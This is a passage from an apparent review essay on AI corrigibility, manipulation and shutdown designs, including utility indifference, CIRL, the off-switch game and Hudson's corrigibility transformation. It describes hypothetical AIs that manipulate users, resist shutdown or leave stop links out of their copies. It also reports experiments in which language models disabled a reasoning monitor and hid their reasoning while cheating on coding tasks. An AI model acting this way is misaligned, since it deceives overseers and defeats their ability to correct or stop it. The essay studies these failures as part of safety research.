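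Observers also can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its actions are harmful, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. The paper describes a medical AI whose record fits two different internal models of the world. The models imply opposite treatments for patients who also take a second drug, and nothing in the record shows which model the AI has. Tests under new conditions would narrow the possibilities, but years of honest reports from good quarters may reveal little about what the scheduling system would write after a bad one.

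**Deception** adds a condition about truth. Sahbane and colleagues use a definition from earlier work by Ward, in which an AI deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes their decision, they falsely believe the claim, and the AI doesn't believe it. The honest report isn't deceptive under this definition because it gives the manager no false belief.

This definition also allows useful advice. In the betting game, Sahbane and colleagues tried a second method that checked each policy the first player might adopt and rejected the deceptive ones. That player then learned to report the number honestly. But the method had to start from a policy known to be safe, and it checked every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

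In the hospital example, however, the slanted report and the guilt plea also pass. The definition counts a person as believing a claim if she acts as though it were true and would act differently if she saw it was false. The manager would keep the system even if she knew about the double bookings, so she doesn't count as believing that there were none. The guilt plea passes because it contains no claim about how well the system works.

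### Looking at the influence itself

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, surveyed existing definitions and found that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. In the hospital case, the messages compare as follows:

| Message | Does the AI gain by influencing her? | Does it intend to? | Is the influence hidden from her? | Is she worse off? |
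|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Slanted report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guilt plea | Yes | Yes | Arguably | No |

Covertness is the only one of the four features that separates the honest report from the other two messages. A definition that treated either incentive or intent as sufficient for manipulation would forbid the honest report. A definition that required all four features would allow all three messages, since none of them leaves the manager worse off.

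Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person knows about an AI's influence, they call it persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. But it isn't clear what the person has to know. The manager may read the whole guilt plea without realising that training favoured such messages because they keep systems running. Asking her whether the message swayed her may not show whether it did, since the question itself can prompt people to answer yes.

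The other features have problems too. A language model can reproduce manipulative tactics from novels without gaining anything by them, so manipulation doesn't always require an incentive. Judging harm requires deciding what is good for the person. Requiring statements to be true doesn't rule out manipulation, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, somebody who wants to stop you from boarding a plane can tell you about real recent crashes.

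Researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The guilt plea fits this definition well, and the slanted report fits if leaving out relevant facts weakens her reasoning. But the word "deliberately" brings back the problem of measuring intention, and the definition gives no formula for the capacity to reason.

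An honest adviser still has to choose how to word a report. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people preferred a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived rather than how many died, although the probabilities were identical. The scheduling system could likewise report truthfully that 99% of bookings went smoothly or that 1% went wrong, and the manager might decide differently depending on which version they read. A definition therefore can't require an adviser's wording to have no influence. Turner's distinction in the wall-painting game is less strict, because it depends only on whether people with different goals would still make different choices.

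### When the AI changes what people want

Now suppose the manager's values change. At first she cares a great deal about her staff being able to run the schedule by hand. After several years of convenience, she no longer does, and she sincerely wants to keep the system. All her beliefs about the system are true. The AI has led her somewhere bad by her old values but has done nothing wrong by her new ones.

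Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, $\theta$ stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content. Bob doesn't want it and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the AI maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, then over three steps it collects

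$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100,$$

which is more than it would get by leaving him alone. So it converts him. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him such content, and the converted Bob would want it always to do so. No policy is best by both standards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when people's values change. Six of them differ mainly in whose values judge the AI:

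| Values that judge the AI | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Their values at the end | The AI may do anything that they will later approve of |
| Their values at the start | Later changes of mind don't count |
| The values they would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping people improve on those values |
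| One "correct" set of values | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of values they could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

The other two objectives use the person's values at each moment, but one forbids the AI from influencing those values at all, and the other makes the AI ignore the future. Ignoring the future doesn't prevent all manipulation, since an AI can still be rewarded immediately for clickbait.

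Judging by the starting values can trap people in those values, though it seems the safest choice for the hospital. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues against freezing people's preferences, because this may prevent the experiences that often change their values. It also argues that people are more likely to trust a better-aligned model, which gives the model more influence over their values.

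Serving a person's starting values can even mean changing the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although each step is worth −10 by his new values.

Comparing people with how they would have changed without the AI leaves them free to change, but somebody then has to decide what "without the AI" means. For a recommender system, Carroll and colleagues' 2023 survey lists random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's system and no platform as possible baselines. In the hospital example, if a rival product would have made the manager just as complacent, the AI had no influence by this standard. If she would otherwise have taken a course that made her more careful, the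 same behaviour by the AI counts as a large influence. Harms's similarity term has the same problem because it also compares a person's values with a baseline.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective in the table as a way to avoid choosing between a person's past and future values. A policy $\pi$ passes if the person would do at least as well under it as under the null policy $\pi_0$, by every set of values that they could come to have:

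$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

The AI must choose a passing policy for which no other passing policy is better under some values and worse under none. This condition resembles Turner's non-obstruction, but uses the person's possible states of mind instead of a list of goals. It protects Bob from the conspiracy content because his original values count against that content. But doing nothing is the only policy that passes in his case, and the same would often be true for an AI that teaches or advises people whose values might change in conflicting ways. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between this kind of caution and judging which influences are acceptable.

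That judgement can't come from the mathematics. Suppose that Bob's AI offers violin lessons instead of conspiracy content. He hates the first lesson and rates it at −100, but comes to love playing and rates each later lesson at +100. The numbers are the same as before, yet many people would be glad that somebody had pushed him through the first lesson. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in their own example can also make the influence seem desirable, so the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right answer.

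Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences and want to govern how. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, and argue that AI should change them only in ways people endorse on reflection. They would also limit how far an AI may shift someone's preferences from those a baseline policy would have produced, with the baseline depending on the context. The layers are useful in the hospital, where the manager could ask whether her new habits fit her lasting concern for patients. But somebody still has to choose the baseline, and the AI may also have changed her lasting values.

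Another approach is to ask people which changes they want. In their survey, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance, for example, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Requiring approval both times would rule out Bob's conversion, because he objected beforehand. It would also allow him to sign up for violin lessons he expects to hate at first. The manager could decide at the outset that her staff must keep practising without the system. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a platform may profit from ignoring such wishes, and that it may be wrong to respect some of them.

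## Which of the older designs would meet these definitions?

Carey and Everitt analysed three earlier designs and one of their own in the shutdown problem. The earlier designs meet the definitions only under strong assumptions, and each can leave the human worse off than a shutdown would. Their own design always meets the definitions, provided its builders can already tell which policies do.

### Paying the AI to accept shutdown

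In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The detonator gives little protection, because a capable AI would try to take control of it or of the person. Armstrong asks what would change if the AI were indifferent to the detonation.

The obvious way to make an AI indifferent is to pay it for shutting down, but Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen payment backfires. Suppose an AI earns 10 for finishing its task, or $c$ for shutting down when somebody asks, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. By giving up 1 of its task reward, it can reassure its overseers and cut that chance to 10%, or alarm them and raise it to 90%. Its expected rewards are:

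- $0.5(10) + 0.5c$ if it leaves the overseers alone;
- $0.9(9) + 0.1c$ if it reassures them;
- $0.1(9) + 0.9c$ if it alarms them.

The AI does better by reassuring people than by leaving them alone if $c$, its reward when the button is pressed, is below 7.75. It does better by alarming them if $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues consider the second case potentially very dangerous, since an AI could do deliberate harm to make people press the button. Setting $c$ to 10, the same reward the AI would get by carrying on, avoids both problems.

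**Utility indifference** calculates the right payment for whatever the AI has done so far. It uses a normal reward $R^N$ for the task and a shutdown reward $R^S$ for stopping when asked. If the human asks for a stop, the AI receives $R^S$ plus a compensation

$$f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0].$$

Its expected total is then

$$P(H=1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] + P(H=0)\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0] + f\big) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1].$$

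Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm adds the compensation to $R^N$, but the terms cancel only if it is added to $R^S$. The total then doesn't depend on the probability of a stop request, so the AI gains nothing by changing that probability.

What happens after a stop request also has no effect on the AI's first decision, which it makes as if nobody will ever ask it to stop. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, called ignorance, in which an agent behaves as though shutdown will certainly not happen. It cites a result by Armstrong that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense.

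An AI that plans this way has no reason to keep its successors under control. Suppose the trading program that copies itself to rented servers earns 10 from the copies, or 9 if it also builds a link for stopping them. The link is useful only if somebody asks for a stop, so the program leaves it out. A penalty of 100 for failing to shut down makes no difference, because it lowers $R^S$ by 100 and raises the compensation by 100.

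Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy, given a large enough penalty for ignoring requests, if four conditions hold:

- An AI that plans as if no stop request will come still ensures that the human is vigilant.
- That AI is still able to shut everything down if a request does come.
- Both requests have some chance of occurring, whatever the AI does.
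- Every policy is cautious.

The trading program breaks the second condition. The first is also a large assumption, because it requires that an AI with no stake in the human's request will leave the human able to make the right one. Even when all four conditions hold, the result covers only requests that this human might make, so it doesn't guarantee full obedience.

### Preparing for both requests

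**Causal indifference** changes the calculation so that the AI prepares for a stop request without trying to influence it. The AI chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

This design adds up the results from two worlds, one in which somebody sets the request to "carry on" and another in which somebody sets it to "stop". Both requests come from interventions, so nothing the AI does beforehand can affect which one arrives. Carey and Everitt classify this as a path-specific objective because it removes the path from the AI's first decision to the human's request.

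The trading program now has a reason to build the link. With the same penalty of 100 for copies that keep trading after a stop request, the two designs score its options as follows:

| What the program builds | Reward if told to carry on | Reward if told to stop | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with a stop link | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
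| Copies without one | 10 | −100 | 10 | −90 |

Carey and Everitt's guarantee is stronger than the one for utility indifference. It requires only that at least one obedient policy exists, whereas utility indifference requires obedience to remain possible after whatever the AI does in pursuit of its task. The resulting policy is fully obedient because the AI has planned for a stop request set by intervention, including one this human would never make. But the guarantee still assumes that the AI's best policy ensures vigilance and is cautious.

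Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, found two other faults. In her version, a hidden mechanism has a tiny chance of jamming the stop button and an equally tiny chance of pressing it. The AI cares only about those two cases. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the AI does neither. But it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it knows whether the button is down.

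One fault is that the AI acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether anyone wanted to press it. An agent with ordinary beliefs could exploit this by offering the AI bets that make sense only on that assumption.

The other fault bears more directly on human control. Suppose people who find the button jammed would try to stop the AI with bombs. The AI cares about the case in which the button jams, and bombs would interfere with its task there, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand into not resisting. An AI can be indifferent to one stop button and still work against every other means of stopping it. Taylor wrote that utility indifference also has both faults, and was unsure whether any version could avoid them.

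### When manipulation pays for another reason

Neither kind of indifference gives an AI a reason to keep its overseer well informed. In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, both designs manipulate a user even though they gain nothing from changing her request.

The user is equally likely to want the AI to carry on or to stop. If the AI doesn't manipulate her, she asks for what she wants. If it does, half the time she asks it to carry on when she would be better off stopping it. The AI's normal reward is 1 for carrying on, plus a bonus $\gamma$ for manipulating her. The bonus doesn't depend on what she asks for. For example, a chatbot might earn the bonus by showing a misleading advertisement that happens to confuse some users about whether they should stop.

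Both designs manipulate her and then obey her:

- Utility indifference counts only the case in which she asks it to carry on. There it earns $1+\gamma$ by manipulating her and 1 by leaving her alone.
- Causal indifference also plans for a stop request. But manipulation doesn't prevent it from obeying one, so it still gains $\gamma$.

Carrying on is worth +1 to a user who wants it and −3 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0:

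| What the user wants | Probability | What she asks for | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| To carry on | 1/2 | To carry on | +1 |
| To stop, and the manipulation fails | 1/4 | To stop | 0 |
| To stop, and the manipulation works | 1/4 | To carry on | −3 |
| *Average* | | | *−1/4* |

An AI that stopped immediately would give her 0, and one that left her alone and obeyed her would give her 1/2. (The formula for her utility in Carey's thesis doesn't produce the reported −1/4, but values of +1 and −3 do.)

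Both designs are obedient here, and both are cautious because stopping leaves the user no worse off. They fail only on vigilance. Any bonus for manipulating the user, however small, is enough to make the AI do it, because neither design gives it a reason not to. With no bonus, the AI would be indifferent between manipulating her and leaving her alone. These designs therefore protect the user's judgement only if nothing the AI does for other reasons happens to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues found the same limitation in path-specific objectives.

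### Learning what the human wants

An AI that cared about its user's welfare would have a reason not to confuse her. In **cooperative inverse reinforcement learning** (CIRL), the AI's objective is the human's utility, but the AI doesn't know what that utility is. It has to infer the human's preferences from her behaviour, including what she asks it to do, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[U]$.

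*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to show why such an AI might not disable its off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once amounts to disabling the switch.

Suppose a gardening robot is thinking of cutting down an old tree, and believes that its owner is equally likely to value this at +6 or −4. Cutting the tree down without asking is worth

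$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-4) = 1$$

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who dislikes the plan will stop it, so waiting is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 3.$$

The robot waits because the owner's decision tells it something it doesn't know.

The robot has less reason to wait if the owner makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, waiting is worth $3 - 5p$, which is better than acting at once only if $p$ is below 40%. A robot that is certain she values the felling at +6 loses by waiting if there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but that if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

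*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. An AI that sincerely serves its user can therefore still override her if it considers her decisions unreliable. Obedience rules out such an override, whatever the AI thinks of her judgement.

Carey and Everitt prove only that CIRL can be shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops whenever it should. Even this result needs four assumptions:

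- The AI can work out the human's values from what it observes.
- Its decision settles whether the system shuts down.
- The human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.
- Apart from her values, the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't.

Under the further conditions of Theorem 10, a shutdown aligned AI must also obey the requests it actually receives. But that theorem relies on the AI being uncertain whether shutdown is better, while the first assumption here is that the AI knows the human's values.

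### A wrong model of the human

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that an AI based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) follows a shutdown instruction only if it takes the instruction as evidence about which actions are valuable. A programming error in its model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey. Carey thought it important to consider systems whose obedience depends on much less, such as one small module that engineers have checked.

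Example 26 shows how much damage a mistaken model can do. To make it concrete, suppose that a user wants a household robot to stop, clean the kitchen or clean the garage, with equal probability. The right job is worth 1 to her, the wrong job is worth −1, and stopping is worth 0. An honest, obedient robot does what she asks, and she can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

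The robot can also manipulate her into asking for something else, and her own utility includes a tiny bonus if it does so and then carries on working. According to the robot's model, a manipulated user names the next option on the list, so "stop" becomes "kitchen", "kitchen" becomes "garage" and "garage" becomes "stop". The robot plans to undo this by moving each request back one place on the list. If its model is right, it always does what she wants and collects the bonus, for a total utility of slightly more than 2/3.

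But suppose that manipulation really moves her two places along the list:

| What she wants | What she asks for | What the robot does | Her utility, ignoring the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Garage | Cleans the kitchen | −1 |
| Kitchen | Stop | Cleans the garage | −1 |
| Garage | Kitchen | Stops | 0 |
| *Average* | | | *−2/3* |

The expected gain of 2/3 has become a loss of 2/3. The honest robot never manipulates her, so it gets 2/3 however manipulation would have affected her and doesn't need a theory of those effects.

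The result depends on the size of the bonus. In Carey's thesis the printed bonus is 1, which would reduce the loss from 2/3 to exactly 0. With a tiny bonus there is still a loss, but manipulating her is worthwhile only if the robot is almost certain of its model. For a bonus of 0.01, it must be more than 99.5% sure. A less certain robot would leave her alone, so the example is about an AI that is confident and wrong.

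The robot is disobedient even if its model is right, because it would clean the garage if a tester set the request to "stop". Theorem 14 therefore implies that it is obstructive under some change of mind that preserves vigilance. Carey and Everitt present the second kind of user as an example of such a change, but she doesn't fit their own definition, because she asks the robot to clean the garage when she needs it to stop.

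### What happens when the AI has learned enough?

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the best-known objection to this approach. An AI that is unsure of its goal might let people switch it off because they know more about the goal than it does. But it would usually do better by staying on, learning what they know, and pursuing the goal itself.

Suppose an AI has three equally likely theories of what it should do, and acting on the right one is worth 1 while acting on either of the others is worth 0. If it picks one now, its expected value is 1/3. If it lets people switch it off, and they would then achieve half of what its goal calls for, it gets 1/2. Accepting shutdown is better than guessing, but if the AI can resist, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on it, it gets 1.

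This is harmless if the AI ends up with the right goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger of a wrong goal with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that shutdown would be better, since they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. It asks them what it is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

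The essay also prints a short debate between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 work on corrigibility. Russell made three main points in defence of the approach:

- The paperclip AI is certain of a terrible goal. This could happen only if its designers had given every reasonable goal a probability of zero from the start.
- Leaving out the exact truth needn't be a disaster. If the AI's final goal gives people at least 99.9% of what the true one would, they are probably still far better off than without it.
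- An AI that isn't sure what people will decide has reason to act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If continued observation is guaranteed to be harmless, it isn't clear why anybody should object.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that moment and begin protecting itself in advance. He also expects that any rule people currently know how to write for learning human values would settle on something far from those values. He thinks even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people could trust but not correct.

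The essay concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Example 26 gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry. Both theories of how manipulation affects the user make all three requests equally likely, so the robot couldn't discover its mistake from her requests alone, however many it received. It would also need to observe whether she was pleased with the results and treat her displeasure as evidence against its model.

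Russell's points make a disaster less likely without making the AI obedient. Even if everything goes as he hopes, the AI is only shutdown aligned, so it may ignore a stop request from someone whose change of mind it can't detect.

The essay also raises a practical objection: most modern AI systems learn by gradual adjustment towards a measurable target, and nobody knows how to insert "maximise this person's hidden utility" into that process. Russell answered that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

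### Imposing the conditions directly

In Carey and Everitt's own design, **constrained optimisation**, designers give the AI any reward $R$, and it chooses the policy with the highest $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R]$ among those that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. The design imposes control through these constraints rather than trying to make it emerge from the AI's incentives.

Any policy the design returns is shutdown instructable by definition, so the proof takes one line. The proof requires only that at least one policy satisfies all three conditions. This is a weak assumption, because always shutting down satisfies them whenever a shutdown leaves the human no worse off than neutral.

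The reward can be badly wrong without breaking the guarantee, but it still affects how useful the AI is. In Example 25, the AI's normal reward is 1 for carrying on plus $\gamma$ for manipulating the user. If it leaves her alone and obeys her, it carries on half the time and earns 1/2. It can't manipulate her and then follow her requests, because she would no longer be vigilant. But it can manipulate her and then always shut down, which satisfies all three conditions and earns $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, it leaves her alone and she gets 1/2, but if $\gamma$ is 0.6, it manipulates her and shuts down, and she gets 0.

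The conditions are difficult to check because doing so requires knowing, for every policy the AI might choose, whether the system would really shut down, whether the human would stay vigilant, and how well off a shutdown would leave them. The last two depend on the human's true utility, which reintroduces the circularity that Carey and Everitt acknowledge. The AI also needs a correct causal model of what counts as shutdown and of how its behaviour affects people's judgement.

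The guarantee can fail if that model is wrong. Suppose the AI in Example 25 wrongly believes that manipulation never affects what the user asks for. The AI then chooses to manipulate her and obey her afterward, because this appears to satisfy every condition and earns $\gamma$ more than leaving her alone. She ends up at −1/4, as she did with the two indifferent designs.

Such errors may do disproportionate damage because the AI picks the policy with the highest reward among those that seem acceptable. If harmful policies tend to earn more reward, one that passes by mistake has a good chance of being chosen. Soares and colleagues gave a similar warning about restraining an agent that already has a reason to manipulate people. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

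## Do newer designs for accepting updates make corrections count?

Two designs from 2025 require less of their builders than constrained optimisation does. Each is meant to make an AI accept corrections even if its designers got its task wrong.

Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto begins *Corrigibility Transformation* with the dilemma that motivated utility indifference. Penalizing an AI for refusing to stop gives it a reason to prevent stop requests, while rewarding it for stopping gives it a reason to provoke them. His method converts almost any goal into one that gives the AI neither reason.

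### Rewarding the AI as if it could refuse

Hudson counts only updates that arrive through designated channels, such as an official stop button. A goal is corrigible if the AI's best actions would stay the same even if such updates could not change its goal. Write $A^*(s)$ for the set of best actions in situation $s$, and $A^*_C(s)$ for that set if the AI's goal were certain to survive updates in a group of situations $C$. The definition requires

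$$A^*(s) = A^*_C(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } C.$$

An AI that takes a detour to disable its stop button fails this test, because the detour would be pointless if its goal were safe anyway.

To build such a goal, Hudson first gives the AI a free way to refuse any update, so it never needs to pay for another way of avoiding one. He then scores each action by what the AI predicts it would earn under its original goal if it took the action *and refused updates*. The AI gets this score whether it refuses or not, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

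$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i = 1].$$

Here $a$ is the action, $i$ is 1 if the AI accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and $Q$ is the predicted long-run reward under the original goal. The AI receives the whole score when it chooses, and it maximizes only that score. It still plans ahead, because $Q$ includes later rewards, but it gains nothing later by having kept its goal.

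Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel. The direct route passes a sensor through which its operator asks it to stop half the time. By making a detour that costs 1, the robot can disconnect the sensor. With a bonus of 0.5, its options score as follows:

| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight, accepts requests | 5 | 10.5 |
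| Disconnects the sensor, would refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disconnects the sensor, would accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight and ignores the operator. If the operator only banned refusals, the robot would disconnect the sensor, since 9 is more than 5. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight and stops when asked. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus whether or not one comes.

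Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't place value on its own survival. Hudson also proves that, until the first request arrives, the AI serves the original goal as well as it would have without the change, assuming that the world responds to the AI's actions and not to its goal.

The definition of a corrigible goal doesn't require the AI to accept any requests. The AI accepts them because developers give it a bonus for doing so. If they gave the bonus for refusing instead, the AI would refuse every request, and its goal would still count as corrigible because its best actions wouldn't depend on whether the goal survived.

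The transformed robot can also disable its switch by accident. Suppose a shorter route is worth 10.2 but takes the robot over the sensor's cable, which it cuts. That route scores 10.7, so the robot takes it, and the operator can no longer stop it. Hudson acknowledges that such side effects are possible. He also notes that the method doesn't discourage the robot from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so developers have to ensure that disrupting the channels always involves at least a slight loss.

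Channels that nobody has designated get no protection. This is partly deliberate, since an AI that accepted updates from anyone would be easy to hijack. But it also means the AI may resist an operator who tries to stop it through one of these channels.

### Tests on grids and language models

Hudson tested the method on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal. On the way it crossed two tiles, each of which tried to shut it down 90% of the time. One tile was a designated channel and the other wasn't, and each had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the other. Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each. With both tiles active at the start, they behaved as follows:

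| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 3% |

The agents that couldn't refuse mostly went for the button, as the dilemma predicts. The transformed agents accepted nearly every request that reached them, and they reached the goal every time the designated tile was off.

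In another grid, an agent earned a reward for picking any fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe ones. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents accepted an update in 5% of the test grids and transformed agents in 98%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, so they were updated in only 30%. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted one in 96%, but where fruit was scarce they did so in only 74%, compared with 95% for transformed agents. Agents with the large reward also sometimes ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one.

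The test with language models used 64 coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly. Hudson told three models to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it noticed. In one version, the goal was to pass without getting caught, and the models could switch the monitor off. In another, the prompt described the transformed goal:

| Model | Disabled monitor, original goal | Disabled monitor, transformed goal | Hid reasoning, original goal | Hid reasoning, transformed goal |
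|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

These differences are large, but the prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that was just following instructions would produce the same result. The experiment therefore shows that these models can follow a description of the goal, but provides little evidence about what a model trained on that goal would do. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly than a prompt, but has not tested this on language models.

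To predict the reward it would get for refusing an update, an AI needs some experience of updates that don't take effect. Hudson suggests that during training, accepting an update should sometimes have no effect. Developers would then have to tolerate some corrections failing while they teach the AI to accept corrections.

### Copies and successors

The transformation scores every action as if the AI would refuse updates, so it gives the AI no reason to keep its copies under control. The trading program would leave out the stop link to earn 10 instead of 9, as it does under utility indifference.

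Hudson's extension also lets the AI refuse updates on behalf of all its descendants. This removes the disadvantage of building copies that people can correct, since the AI's score assumes it could block those corrections too. He then adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible, or that might create others that aren't. The penalty has to be larger than anything the AI could gain by creating such an agent. With a penalty of 100, copies without a link score −90, so the program builds the link.

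The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal, but he has no general definition of creating an agent. The list might not include a program hiring a person to write its successor.

### Who makes sure the request is right?

None of this helps the human decide what to ask for. Hudson says his method covers obedience, and Carey and Everitt's other two conditions, vigilance and caution, must come from the original goal. But people want to correct an AI mainly when its original goal is wrong, and an AI with the wrong goal can't be relied on to keep them informed.

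The chatbot that earns a bonus for showing a misleading advertisement illustrates the gap. The transformed bot shows the advertisement because doing so earns $1 + \gamma$ if the bot would refuse to stop, while leaving it out earns 1. The bot then does whatever its confused users ask, and they end up at −1/4 on average, the same as under both kinds of indifference.

Somebody also has to decide who may send updates. Hudson warns that a person with access to a designated channel could redirect a socially useful AI to serve private interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to control access.

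### When the AI and the human know different things

An overseer may choose badly only because the AI has seen something she hasn't. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves this case out, since its human has all the information the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The AI and the human each see only part of the situation, but the AI still has the same three moves. Both get the same payoff, so their goals are identical.

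In their main example, an AI has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best plan therefore has the AI act without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the AI shares her aims.

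Giving the human more information doesn't always help. In a second example there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see either the first digit of the version number or the whole of it. If she responds as well as she can, the average payoffs are:

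| What the user sees | AI always asks | AI runs A at once and asks about B |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1 | 5/6 |
| Whole number | 7/6 | 4/3 |

Once she knows her exact version, the AI does better by asking her less, because its questions also give her information. If the AI asks only about code B, she knows the code is B whenever it asks, and she can then refuse in the one case with a loss of 5. When she could see only the first digit, she couldn't pick out that case, so knowing the code was less useful.

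Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is again among the best policies. But a limited channel can make the AI ask less. In one of their constructions, a single extra message turns an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. They also consider a human who draws no conclusions from being asked. Giving her more information can lower the shared payoff, so the AI may do better by keeping her less informed. An AI that serves its user's interests therefore doesn't always have a reason to help her be vigilant.

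The model has only one round, and it costs nothing to ask. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Five utilities in order of priority

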